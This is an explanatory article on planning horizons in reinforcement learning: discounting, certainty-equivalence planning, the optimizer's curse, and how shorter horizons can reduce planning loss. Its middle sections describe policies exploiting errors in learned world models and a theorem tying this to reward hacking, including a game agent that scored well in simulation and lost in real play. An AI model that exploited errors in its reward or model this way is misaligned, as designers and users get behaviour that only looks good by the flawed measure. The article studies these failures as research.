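# Why planning less far ahead can work better when the model is wrong, and what that means for safety arguments

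## What is a planning horizon, and why can it differ from the horizon that matters?

An agent plans when it uses a model of its environment to work out the consequences of its possible actions, then acts on the result. This is common in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) and in control engineering. The planning horizon is how far ahead the planner looks. Looking further takes more computation, and if the model is exact, no horizon gives a better plan than the one the problem specifies. So engineers who shorten the horizon have usually done it for speed and accepted a somewhat worse plan. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) gave a different reason in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. When an agent has estimated its model from limited data, planning with a shorter horizon can produce a better plan, even when the plan is judged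 over the longer horizon. This also matters for AI safety arguments that reason from what an exact optimizer would do, because an agent with a deliberately shortened horizon is not an exact optimizer.

### Discounting and the effective horizon

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a decision problem with states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. A policy assigns an action to every state, so with ten states and two actions there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible policies.

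The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much a reward loses for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now; at γ = 0.99 it still counts for 90%. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted future rewards:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁ is the reward on the first step from state s. If every reward is 1, the sum comes to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. This quantity is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter. It has a more concrete reading too. As *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) recalls from work by Derman in 1970, one may drop the discounting and imagine instead a process that halts at each step with probability 1−γ. At γ = 0.99 the process has a one-in-a-hundred chance of ending at every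 step, and it lasts 100 steps on average.

The word "roughly" is needed because discounting has no sharp edge. With equal rewards at every step and γ = 0.99, the rewards that come after step 100 still carry about 37% of the total value. A planner that searches to a fixed depth, by contrast, ignores everything past that depth. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, needed to convert the one into the other, since their algorithm plans by growing a tree of simulated futures from the current state and has to stop somewhere. If rewards are at most Rmax and the planner can tolerate an error of ε from stopping early, the depth it needs is

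H = log_γ( ε(1−γ) / Rmax ).

With rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 1% of the largest possible value, the formula gives 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 459 steps at γ = 0.99, between four and five effective horizons in both cases. The running time of their algorithm grows exponentially with H. Even a tree with two actions and a single sample of each has about a thousand branches at depth 10 and about 10³⁰ at depth 100. In practice, people plan less deeply. Jiang and colleagues report that tree-search planners such as UCT, which simulates many futures and concentrates on the promising ones, usually plan to a depth of 1/(1−γ).

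### Two discount factors

So far γ has been both part of the problem, where it determines how much the future counts, and a setting of the planning algorithm. Jiang and colleagues separate the two. The evaluation discount factor is used to judge the agent's behaviour, and the designer cannot adjust it without changing the problem. The planner uses the guidance discount factor, which the designer is free to choose and may set lower than the evaluation discount factor.

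Some designers already use a planning horizon that differs from the one that matters, without giving the practice a name. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, observe that early practitioners working in toy and simulated environments tend to copy the large discount factors used in the literature on Atari games, while people with real applications and little data often treat the task as a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent considers only the immediate reward. This amounts to planning with γ = 0. They also write that a higher discount factor gives a better policy with unlimited data but rarely does in practice, contrary to a common belief.

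The problems that arise depend on where the model comes from. In the simplest case, the agent tries each action in each state several times and counts the outcomes. If an action led to a certain state in 3 of 5 trials, the estimated probability is 0.6. The agent then computes the optimal policy for the estimated model and follows it, which is called certainty-equivalence planning. In *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025) describe it as the behaviour the agent would compute if it were certain that its estimate was exactly right.

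This is a respectable method. The estimate approaches the truth as the data grow, and Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues show that when the designer demands a very small probability of failure, the method needs about as few samples, in the worst case, as any method could. For a fixed tolerance, though, that number grows with the cube of 1/(1−γ), so moving from an effective horizon of 10 to one of 100 requires about a thousand times as much data. Many agents do not have that much data but plan anyway.

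Planning loss is the value lost in the true environment, at the evaluation discount factor, by following the planner's policy instead of the best one. It reflects the combined effect of the wrong model and the chosen horizon. If the loss differs between states, the definition takes the largest. The definition evaluates both policies over the long horizon, so a planner with a low guidance discount factor doesn't reduce its planning loss just by doing well over its own short horizon.

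Jiang and colleagues write γ* for the guidance discount factor that makes the planning loss smallest. *POMRL* (2022), a later paper on planning with models learned across many related tasks, calls 1/(1−γ*) the "optimal effective planning horizon". If the model is exact, γ* can be as high as the evaluation discount factor, and planning with a lower discount factor only saves computation. If the model is wrong, γ* may be lower. But computing γ* requires knowing the true environment, and an agent that knew it would not need an estimated model.

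### Stay or gamble

For example, an agent starts in a state with two actions. "Stay" gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent in the same state, so always staying gives 1 per step forever. "Gamble" gives 0 now, then moves the agent with probability p to a state that gives 2 per step forever, and otherwise to a state that gives 0 forever. A policy fixes one action per state, so there are only two policies to compare, always staying and gambling immediately.

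Staying has value 1/(1−γ). Gambling has value 2γp/(1−γ), with the extra factor of γ because the rewards start one step later. Since the denominators are the same, a planner gambles when 2γp exceeds 1.

Suppose the evaluation discount factor is 0.99 and the true p is 0.2, so staying is worth 100 and gambling is worth 39.6. The agent has seen three of five trial gambles succeed, so it estimates p as 0.6. If it plans with a discount factor of 0.99, it computes 2 × 0.99 × 0.6 = 1.188, which is more than 1, so it gambles. It expects this to be worth 118.8, but the true value is 39.6, a planning loss of 60.4. If it plans with 0.8 and the same wrong estimate, it computes 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so it stays and has no planning loss.

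A fixed search depth gives the same answers. A planner that looks five steps ahead and adds up rewards without discounting gets 5 for staying and 2 × 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 for gambling, so it stays. One that looks 100 steps ahead gets 100 for staying and 118.8 for gambling, so it gambles. As a rule of thumb, a depth of H steps is equivalent to a discount factor γ when H = 1/(1−γ). The rule is exact in this problem but less reliable when large rewards lie just beyond the cut-off.

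If the true p is 0.6, the estimate was right and gambling is worth 118.8, but the planner at 0.8 still stays. It loses 18.8, none of it because of model error. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) studies this loss, which comes from using a short horizon with an accurate model. Lefebvre and Durand bound the whole planning loss by the sum of a bias, which comes from the short horizon, and a variance, which comes from the wrong model. The 18.8 here is all bias, while the earlier 60.4 was all variance.

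Neither case alone shows which discount factor is better, because the agent could have drawn a sample other than three successes in five. The table lists every possible sample and its probability under each of the two values of p.

| Successes in 5 trials | Estimate of p | Planner at 0.99 | Planner at 0.8 | Probability if p = 0.2 | Probability if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | stays | stays | 32.8% | 1.0% |
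| 1 | 0.2 | stays | stays | 41.0% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 0.4 | stays | stays | 20.5% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 0.6 | gambles | stays | 5.1% | 34.6% |
| 4 | 0.8 | gambles | gambles | 0.6% | 25.9% |
| 5 | 1 | gambles | gambles | 0.03% | 7.8% |

If p is 0.2, gambling is the mistake. The planner at 0.99 gambles in 5.8% of samples and loses 60.4 each time, so its expected loss is about 3.5. The planner at 0.8 gambles in only 0.7% of samples, and its expected loss is about 0.4. If p is 0.6, staying is the mistake. The planner at 0.99 stays in 32% of samples and loses about 6.0 on average, while the planner at 0.8 stays in 66% and loses about 12.5.

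The two planners differ only in the row with three successes, so the entire gain or loss from the short horizon in this example comes from that row. The short horizon does better by about 3.1 if p is 0.2 and worse by about 6.5 if p is 0.6. Someone who thinks the two values are equally likely should therefore plan at 0.99. The short horizon does better on average only if someone believes, before seeing any trials, that p is 0.2 with a probability above roughly 68%.

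More data further weakens the case for planning at 0.8. That planner gambles only when its estimate of p exceeds 0.625, however many trials the estimate is based on. After five thousand trials of a gamble with p = 0.6, its estimate will almost certainly be close to 0.6, so it will stay and lose the full 18.8. With five trials it lost less on average, because a lucky sample sometimes led it to gamble, which was the right choice. The planner at 0.99 gambles when its estimate exceeds about 0.505, so its expected loss falls towards zero as the number of trials grows. A guidance discount factor that works well with a small sample can therefore work poorly with a large one.

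### How much horizon the problem needs

The evaluation discount factor of 0.99 gives this problem an effective horizon of 100 steps, but the right decision requires much less foresight. If p is 0.6, gambling is the best policy in the true environment at every discount factor above 0.833, so an effective horizon of just over six steps is enough. If p is 0.2, gambling is wrong at every discount factor, so even an agent that considers only the next reward acts correctly.

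This threshold is called the Blackwell discount factor. In any MDP with finitely many states and actions, there is a discount factor beyond which an optimal policy stays optimal however much further ahead the agent looks. Lefebvre and Durand take this result from Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), and they measure planning losses against the Blackwell discount factor rather than one specified by the designer. A planner with a perfect model could stop at the Blackwell discount factor and lose nothing. In this example, the agent would need to know p to find it, which is the same difficulty as with γ*.

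Papers use the term "effective horizon" in different ways. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) studies undiscounted problems with a fixed length T and A actions, and uses the term for a number H such that about T²Aᴴ samples are enough to learn the problem. This H is a property of the problem, much like the Blackwell point, whereas 1/(1−γ), which is also called the effective horizon, depends only on the chosen discount factor.

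The planner at 0.8 has the same estimate of p as the planner at 0.99 and trusts it just as much. It values the gamble less because the gamble pays a step late, and when p was 0.2, the gamble was also the action that the model overrated. A theorem by Jiang and colleagues explains why a lower discount factor can protect against estimation error more generally. But the protection comes from a preference for early reward, and the model isn't necessarily right about early rewards.

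Suppose the timing is reversed. The safe action now gives no reward for two steps and then 1 per step forever. The gamble starts at the first step and gives 2 per step forever with probability p, and otherwise nothing. Let p be 0.2 again, and suppose the agent sees two successes in five trials, which happens about one time in five. It estimates p as 0.4, which is too high, as before. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent values the gamble at 80 and the safe action at 98, so it correctly chooses the safe action. With a discount factor of 0.8, it values the gamble at 4 and the safe action at 3.2, so it gambles and, over the long horizon, loses on average 58 of the 98 it could have had.

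## Why does a planner seek out the errors in its own model?

In the stay-or-gamble problem, the agent's estimate of p is right on average, so if the true p is 0.2, the estimates average 0.2 over many repeats of its five trials. But the planner at 0.99 gambles only after three or more successes, and in those samples the estimate averages 0.62, about three times too high. When it gambles, it expects an average value of about 124 from an action worth 39.6. The planner selects actions for high estimated value, not for errors, but an error that inflates an action's value makes the planner more likely to choose it.

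### Picking the highest estimate

Suppose many policies have the same true value, and the planner's estimate of each one is unbiased, with an independent Gaussian error. The policy with the highest estimate is the one with the highest error, and that error tends to grow with the number of policies. On average, the planner overrates this policy by about 1.5 standard deviations if there are 10 policies, 2.5 if there are 100, and 3.2 if there are 1,000.

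Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper. Smith and Winkler (2007) revised that paper's figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. With three equally good alternatives, the expected disappointment (the estimate for the chosen alternative minus its true value) is 0.85 standard deviations. It shrinks as the alternatives move apart, because errors then decide the choice less often. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54 and the decision maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time. At two standard deviations, these numbers are 0.21 and 92%. The 2006 paper had given disappointments of 0.22 and 0.05 for these two cases, so the curse fades much more slowly than that paper reported.

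Policies in an MDP don't have independent errors, because they share the same estimated transitions and rewards. Suppose an agent passes once through each of ten states, chooses between two equally good actions in each, and estimates the reward of every action with an independent error of standard deviation 1. The 1,024 policies then depend on only 20 errors. In each state the planner takes the better-looking action and overrates it by 0.56 on average, so it overrates the whole policy by 5.6. The error of one fixed policy has a standard deviation of √10, so the overrating is about 1.8 standard deviations. It would be about 3.2 if the policies had independent errors. The overrating still grows in proportion to the number of states in which the planner has a choice, while the typical error of a fixed policy grows only with the square root of that number.

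### Overrating and real loss in a mail-order catalogue

*Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) studies the values computed from an estimated MDP. Its simplest example has a single state and two actions, both with random rewards that average zero. If the rewards have a variance of 1 and the agent samples each action 25 times, the larger of the two sample averages has an expected value of about 0.11. A planner with γ = 0.99 adds this up over an effective horizon of 100 steps and estimates a value of about 11 for an action whose true value is zero. Choosing that action causes no loss, because the other action's true value is also zero. Since a planner can overrate its policy without any planning loss, Mannor and colleagues measured overestimation and planning loss separately.

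The researchers used the records of 1.72 million customers of a mail-order clothing company. Each customer was in one of 64 states, defined by how recently and how often they had bought and how expensive their purchases were. At each mailing date, the company could send a catalogue or not. The researchers treated the model estimated from all the data as the truth. They began with the policy the company had followed, which involves no optimization. Models estimated from 250 separate parts of the data put its value at $28.65 per customer on average. The full data gave $28.54, and the difference was not statistically significant. Individual estimates were typically off by about a dollar, some too high and some too low.

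Optimization skewed the errors toward overestimating the chosen policy's value. Mannor and colleagues estimated a model from 1% of the data, about 1.6 million observations, and computed the optimal policy for it. The model overestimated that policy's value by about 6.3% of the best achievable value of $33.59, or roughly $2. With 20% of the data and a discount factor of 0.98, the overestimate was 1.6%, and the policy's true value was 0.9% below the best achievable. The best policy was worth about 17% more than the company's old one, so planning with the estimated model was still well worth doing.

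The overrating is easy to correct. The researchers estimated a second model from data the planner had not used and evaluated the policy in that model. This corrects the estimate of the policy's value but does not improve the policy, and they write that they have no solution for that part of the problem.

The catalogue data also suggest that a longer horizon does not always make the curse worse. The overrating was 1.2% of the best value at a discount factor of 0.5, 1.8% at 0.95 and only 0.4% at 0.996. The problem had few states and a great deal of data, conditions in which errors are mild.

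### From model bias to model exploitation

Control engineers knew about this problem before reinforcement learning had a name for it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) traces the terms "model bias" and "compounding error" to control theory, and the use of "exploit" at least as far back as a 1996 paper by Schneider on learning to control a system safely. The phrase "model exploitation" came into use after 2018, when Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a learned model. As Kieto (2026) recounts in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, the controller took advantage of the model's errors, and Ha and Schmidhuber countered this by making the model noisier. By 2020, researchers were using "hallucinating value" for a related fault in Dyna, a design that mixes real experience with experience simulated in a learned model. In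 this fault, the agent raises its estimate of a real state's value because the model predicts that the state leads to a valuable one that doesn't exist.

Kieto's own experiment is a recent case of a policy that worked only in its model. It used a computer game in which two teams of five heroes fight over lanes and towers. Kieto trained a model of the game, starting from 2,000 recorded games, then trained a policy only inside that model and tested it in real games against the opponent supplied with the software. At first the policy won none. After Kieto lengthened the simulated games and changed the reward, it won 33.7% of its games on the Radiant side.

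Further training in the model then ruined the policy. In two runs it repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates, while the simulated games indicated steady progress. Kieto attributes this to a reward that penalized deaths and a model that overestimated the experience points a hero could gain safely, so that avoiding fights earned a high reward in simulation. In real games the policy stopped fighting and lost. None of the quantities Kieto measured inside the model tracked the collapse. Their correlations with real wins were at most 0.37 in magnitude, compared with 0.84 for real kills and 0.82 for real deaths.

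The model was also less accurate on the games this policy played, where it predicted 1.79 times the real number of tower falls. On its training data it predicted about the right number. Some of the difference arose because the policy's games were unlike those the model was trained on, but the errors favoured the policy, as one would expect after selection.

Kieto then retrained the model continually on the policy's newest real games, removed the death penalty, and penalized the policy for deviating from the version that had done best in real play. The new policy won 421 of 600 games (70.2%) on the radiant side. It won none on the other side, but the supplied opponent also won none on that side when it played against itself. These results come from one game and a single-author preprint, and the changes required about 46,000 real games, most of them used to choose which version of the policy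 to keep.

Exploitation doesn't show up in every system that optimizes against a learned model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares predicted and actual returns on a simulated task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each, and reports only small differences. Its planner looks a short way ahead, takes one action, then plans again from the state it has reached. The paper gives this as the probable reason the differences are small, but has no experiment that isolates the effect.

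### Exploitation as an inverted ranking

If a model overrated every policy by the same amount, the planner would still choose the best one. To cause a loss, the model has to get the order of some policies wrong. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues therefore define exploitation by ranking. Hold the reward fixed and take a set of policies. A model is exploitable on that set if it contains two policies π and π′ with

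V_true(π) > V_true(π′) and V_model(π′) > V_model(π),

where V is the value of a policy from the starting state or states, in the true environment or in the model.

The stay-or-gamble problem fits the definition when p is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.6, because gambling then has a higher value than staying in the model. If the estimate is 0.4, the model is still wrong, but gambling has a value of 79.2 in it and staying has a value of 100, so the order is correct. The order is also correct if the agent may randomize, gambling with some fixed probability at each step. A higher probability of gambling means a lower value whether p is 0.2 or 0.4, so the wrong model and the true environment rank all policies in the same order. Two models that do this are called equivalent. A model in which all policies have the same value is called trivial.

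The main theorem is that on any policy set containing an open subset, every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent models is exploitable. A policy set contains an open subset if it includes some randomized policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. The set of all randomized policies is one example.

The proof uses the gradient of the value, which gives the rate at which a policy's value changes as each action probability changes. Suppose raising the probability of some action in state A increases the value at a rate of 10, both in the true environment and in the model. Raising the probability of some action in state B increases the value at a rate of 1 in the true environment and 2 in the model. If we raise the probability in A by 0.01 and lower the one in B by 0.07, the true value changes by 0.10 − 0.07 = +0.03, and the model's value changes by 0.10 − 0.14 = −0.04.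 The new policy is better than the old one, but the model ranks it lower. A step like this exists whenever the true gradient and the model's gradient point in different directions, however small the angle between them.

The two models avoid an inversion only if their gradients point in the same direction at every policy in the open subset. The value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and for such functions, what holds throughout a small region extends to the whole space. Gradients aligned throughout the open subset would therefore be aligned for all policies, and the two models would rank all policies alike. They would then be equivalent, which the theorem excludes.

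The theorem also covers the set of policies whose value is within any chosen margin of the best, and the set of almost deterministic policies. Misranking is therefore not limited to strange policies that no planner would return.

The result also applies to short horizons. At a discount factor of 0, transitions don't affect value, so no transition model can cause misranking if the rewards are correct. At any higher discount factor, two models are exploitable unless they are equivalent at that discount factor. Lowering the guidance discount factor therefore may not remove every inversion, but it does limit their size, and the same paper uses that limit to derive a safe horizon.

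### The link to reward hacking

The definition follows one that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for reward hacking, in which an agent does well by the reward function its designers wrote down and badly by the one they intended. In their version, the environment is fixed and two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. They proved that this too is unavoidable on policy sets that contain an open subset, but their proof relies on value being linear in the reward. Value is not linear in the transition probabilities, so Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues needed the gradient argument, which proves both results.

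They also show that every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. Suppose π has a higher return than π′ in the true environment but a lower one in the model. The new reward for each state–action pair is how often π′ visits it in the true environment minus how often π does, with later visits discounted. In the true environment, π′ has the higher return under this new reward and π has the higher return under the original, so the two rewards are a hackable pair. A wrong reward could therefore produce any misranking that a wrong model produces. The two failures may still look different in practice, since the new reward is built for one pair of policies and need not resemble anything a designer would write.

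The reduction doesn't work in reverse, because some mistakes about the reward can't be reproduced by mistakes about the dynamics. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for action 1 in every state and another gives 1 for action 2 in every state. They rank always taking action 1 and always taking action 2 in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. But under either reward function, the transitions don't affect the values of these two policies, so no wrong model of the transitions can reverse their order.

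### What the theorem does not prove

The theorem shows that some pair of policies is misranked, but not which pair or whether the planner will choose either of them. Suppose three policies are truly worth 100, 60 and 50, and the model's estimates are 100, 50 and 60. This model is exploitable by the definition, but the planner still picks the best policy, so its planning loss is zero.

The result about near-optimal policies has a similar limit. If every policy in the set has a true value within 1 of the best, the theorem guarantees a misranked pair in that set, but choosing the worse one loses at most 1 in true value. The harm comes from a policy whose value is near the top in the model but far below the top in the true environment. The theorem doesn't rule out such a policy, but it doesn't show that one exists.

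Inversions also vary greatly in size, and a model's error does not reliably predict that size. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* measures model error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the model's and the true environment's probabilities for any event one step ahead. It compares models of a three-state problem at a discount factor of 0.9, where no policy can be worth more than 10. A model with an error of 0.81 had a largest inversion of 0.66, while another with a smaller error, 0.64, had a largest inversion of 4.35. A model with an error of 0.14 ranked all the tested policies correctly. The paper acknowledges that small, rare inversions are unlikely to matter for safety, and proposes a graded definition that ignores inversions below a chosen size.

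Finally, the theorem assumes that the policy set contains an open subset, but many planners choose from a finite set. Certainty-equivalence planning can always settle on a deterministic policy, and a problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies. The paper has no general result for finite sets, but it gives an example with three policies in which, whatever the transitions are, the first earns a reward of 1 at every step, the second earns 0 at every step, and the third earns something in between. The paper treats this as a negative result because it rules out a general guarantee that a model can rank policies differently from the truth and still be unexploitable. The example is harmless for a planner, though, because every possible model ranks the three policies correctly.

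The theorem shows that wrong rankings almost always exist somewhere, and the optimizer's curse explains why a planner tends to end up at a policy its model overrates. How much value the planner loses depends on the problem, as the difference between the catalogue and the battle game shows.

### Repairing the model

To deal with exploitation of model errors, many methods penalize the policy for entering states where the model is uncertain, or discard simulated experience from those states. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, explains that the uncertainty threshold is hard to set because a strict one discards useful experience and a loose one admits states that the model cannot predict.

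*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) tries to correct the model instead, without collecting new demonstrations. A judge sees two simulated transitions and picks the more physically plausible one, and training makes that transition more likely under the model. The judge has to choose by plausibility because choosing by success can reinforce the model's errors. In the paper's maze example, one simulated path reaches the goal in 3 steps by passing through a wall, while another takes 7 steps around it. A judge asked for the better solution may choose the path through the wall. RENEW also trains several copies of the model and concentrates its questions on states where the copies disagree, since that is where data were scarce.

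The researchers trained models of mazes on 500 transitions per copy, then used 1,600 labels to correct them. The table gives the percentage of transitions each model predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs. "Uniform questions" means the same number of labels spread evenly over the states.

| Maze size | Before correction | Uniform questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
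| 10×10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15×15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20×20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In the 10×10 maze, errors fell from 12.4% of transitions to 2.8%. The advantage of choosing where to ask shrinks as the mazes grow, and in the two largest mazes the confidence intervals of the two methods overlap. On two small control tasks with continuous states, asking questions uniformly did better when each question compared only two candidates. Learning from preferences also takes far more data. Learning a model from scratch took around a million preference labels to match what about a thousand recorded transitions provide.

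The labels came from a program that knew the true dynamics, so the experiment does not show how well human judges would do. Bhamidipaty and colleagues did not train a policy in either the original or the corrected model. They measured errors and uncertainty, which make exploitation possible, whereas Kieto measured wins in the real game. The difference matters in a maze because one wall that the model treats as open can create a false shortcut. The corrected 10×10 model still gets about 3 in 100 transitions wrong, and a planner that searches for the shortest path will use any of those errors that makes the path shorter.

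## Why can looking less far ahead give a better plan?

Correcting a model takes labels or new data, and some errors remain. A designer can instead lower the guidance discount factor, which gives less weight to the model's errors about the distant future. *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* (Petrik and Scherrer, 2008) showed how large the benefit can be.

### Tetris with a lower discount factor

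In Tetris, a line removed late in the game counts as much as one removed early, so the evaluation discount factor is 1. Petrik and Scherrer trained a program with approximate value iteration, which starts from a rough estimate of the value of each position and repeatedly improves it by looking one move ahead. Tetris has too many positions to store a value for each, so the program estimated values from standard features of the board. It removed about 4,000 lines per game when trained with a discount factor of 1, and slightly more than 20,000 when trained with discount factors between 0.84 and 0.88. These are averages over ten training runs, each scored on 100 games. The best earlier programs of this kind had removed about 6,000.

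The errors came from the value formula, which could not fit every position, rather than from a shortage of data. Petrik and Scherrer bounded the loss by the sum of a discount error and an approximation error. The discount error is the change in the optimal value when a guidance discount factor β replaces the evaluation discount factor γ, and it grows as β falls. The approximation error comes from the value formula. Its standard bound shrinks quickly as β falls, because it contains the cube of 1/(1−β). If rewards are at most 1, the sum is

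1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−β) + 2βε/(1−β)³,

where ε is the error of a single update as a fraction of the largest possible value. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the sum is smallest at β ≈ 0.77, where it equals 6.9. No policy can lose more than 10 in such a problem, so this is a weak guarantee. At γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.00002 is already enough to make some lower β better in the formula.

Petrik and Scherrer did not think this fully explained their result. The standard bound can overstate the true error by a factor of up to 1/(1−γ), which is 1,000 for a version of blackjack with γ = 0.999. As β rises, the true approximation error may grow only as fast as the discount error shrinks, in which case lowering β might gain nothing.

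They therefore proposed another explanation, based on how rarely Tetris gives a reward. Each piece covers four squares and a line has ten, so a line disappears every 2.5 moves on average, while the value formula introduces errors at every move. A lower discount factor can then remove more error than reward. Treating 0.99 as equivalent to 1 for Tetris, they calculated that a discount factor β of 0.89 or less should help if the approximation error is at least 40% of the largest value that a reward of 1 per step could give. That is a very large error, and neither explanation predicts a fivefold improvement.

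### Planning as a kind of overfitting

Jiang and colleagues credit Petrik and Scherrer as the first to show that a short horizon can reduce the loss from approximation errors. Jiang and colleagues study errors from scarce data, and they explain the benefit by analogy with overfitting in supervised learning. In supervised learning, empirical risk minimization selects the model with the lowest error on the training data from a class of candidates. If the class is too rich for the amount of data, the selected model fits the noise and does badly on new data. A smaller class can do better, even if it leaves out the best model.

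| Supervised learning | Planning with an estimated model |
|---|---|
| Training examples | Samples of each action in each state |
| Class of candidate models | Policies that could be optimal |
| Choosing the model with the lowest training error | Choosing the policy with the highest value in the estimated model |
| Restricting the class | Lowering the guidance discount factor |

The first three rows of the table follow from the definitions. The last row needs a proof, because a lower discount factor changes how the planner values policies but does not obviously rule any of them out.

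### Which policies could be optimal?

Let Π(γ) be the set of policies that are optimal at discount factor γ for at least one choice of transition probabilities, with the states, actions and rewards held fixed. An agent that knows the rewards and plans at γ with estimated transitions will choose a policy from this set, whatever data it sees.

In the stay-or-gamble problem, gambling gives up an immediate reward of 1. Under the transitions most favourable to gambling, gambling leads to a reward of 2 per step forever, and staying leads to nothing after the first reward. Gambling is then worth 2γ/(1−γ) and staying is worth 1, so gambling can be optimal only if γ is above 1/3. Below that, Π(γ) contains only the policy of staying, so the planner stays whatever sample it gets.

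Theorem 1 of Jiang and colleagues makes three claims about this set.

At γ = 0 the set has one member, provided no state has a tie for the highest immediate reward. Only the immediate reward counts, so the transitions don't matter, and the optimal policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state.

**The set never loses members as γ grows.** Suppose a policy is optimal at γ for transitions T, and let γ′ be a larger discount factor. We need transitions T′ that make the same policy optimal at γ′. Jiang and colleagues construct them by adding self-loops. In T′, every action does nothing with probability α, leaving the agent in the same state, and otherwise works as it does in T. For any policy with rewards R, its value V′ under T′ at γ′ satisfies

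V′ = R + γ′[(1−α)TV′ + αV′],

where TV′ is the expected value of V′ at the next state under T. Setting α = (γ′−γ)/(γ′(1−γ)) and collecting the V′ terms gives

V′ = V · (1−γ)/(1−γ′),

where V is the policy's value under T at γ. The factor (1−γ)/(1−γ′) is the same for all policies, so T′ at γ′ ranks them exactly as T does at γ, and the optimal policy is the same.

For example, if γ = 0.8 and γ′ = 0.99, then α is about 0.96, so an action takes effect about once in 25 steps, and every value is 20 times as large. A planner using γ′ in this slowed-down environment looks 20 times as far ahead as a planner using γ in the original environment, but makes the same choices.

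**For γ close enough to 1, the set has at least |A|^(|S|−2) members**, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, provided the best immediate reward is not the same in every state. Let s* be the state with the highest available reward, and let s′ be a state whose best reward is lower. Take any policy that chooses the highest-reward action in these two states, with any choice of actions in the others. Choose the transitions so that s* and s′ can never be left, and so that in every other state the policy's action leads to s* and any other action leads to s′. Deviating from the policy then reduces discounted future reward by the difference between the two best rewards, multiplied by γ/(1−γ). This multiplier grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the loss eventually outweighs any immediate gain. If the two rewards differ by 0.1 and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, a γ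 above 0.91 is enough.

The count comes from letting the policy choose any action in all but two states. Jiang and colleagues describe it as "almost all" policies, but with two actions per state it is a quarter of them, or 256 out of 1,024 in a problem with ten states.

Theorem 1 doesn't specify how the set grows between these extremes. If it stayed at one policy for most values of the discount factor γ and then jumped to hundreds, γ would be a poor way to control its size. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) estimated the growth by simulation in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For random problems with ten states and two actions, they fixed the rewards, drew transitions at random, and recorded each new optimal policy until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new ones. The count rose gradually, roughly as 11e^γ − 10, which gives 1 policy at γ = 0, about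 8 at 0.5 and about 20 at 0.99.

The construction in the proof already works at γ = 0.99 if the best rewards in two of the ten states differ by more than about 0.01, which is almost certain with random rewards. The simulation found twenty policies, well below 256, so it must have missed most of the set. Sampling random transitions finds the policies that are optimal fairly often, so the gradual growth describes those policies rather than the whole set.

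### A bound on the planning loss

Theorem 2 turns the size of the set into a bound on the planning loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are known, and the agent has n samples of each action in each state. Let H be the effective horizon of the evaluation discount factor γ_eval and h that of the guidance discount factor γ, which is no higher than γ_eval. With probability at least 1−δ,

planning loss ≤ (H − h) + 2h²c, where c = √( ln(2|S||A||Π(γ)|/δ) / (2n) ).

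Here |Π(γ)| is the number of policies in the set. H − h is the loss from the short horizon, and 2h²c is the loss from using an estimated model. Lowering γ raises the first term and reduces the second. Jiang and colleagues write the first term as (γ_eval − γ)/((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)). This equals H − h because the numerator is (1−γ) − (1−γ_eval), so the fraction splits into 1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ).

The proof starts with the effect of discounting alone. Since rewards are not negative, any policy is worth at least as much at γ_eval as at γ. The difference is at most H − h, the gain for a policy that earns 1 at every step. This bounds the loss from the short horizon. The remaining term is the planner's loss at its own discount factor γ in the true environment.

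That loss comes from errors in the model's value estimates. The planner chose a policy whose estimated value is at least as high as that of the policy that is truly best at γ. If neither estimate is off by more than e, the chosen policy is at most 2e worse. Both policies belong to Π(γ), since each is optimal for some transitions, so the model's errors about policies outside the set don't affect this bound.

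To bound e, we start from the fact that a policy's value at discount factor γ lies between 0 and h. For each action in each state, the model estimates the expected value of the next state by averaging over n samples. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can be from its mean. Applied to every state, action and policy in Π(γ) at once, it gives an error of at most hc, with probability at least 1−δ. This error can recur at every step, so over the planner's effective horizon the errors can add up to h times as much. This gives e ≤ h²c, and doubling it gives the bound.

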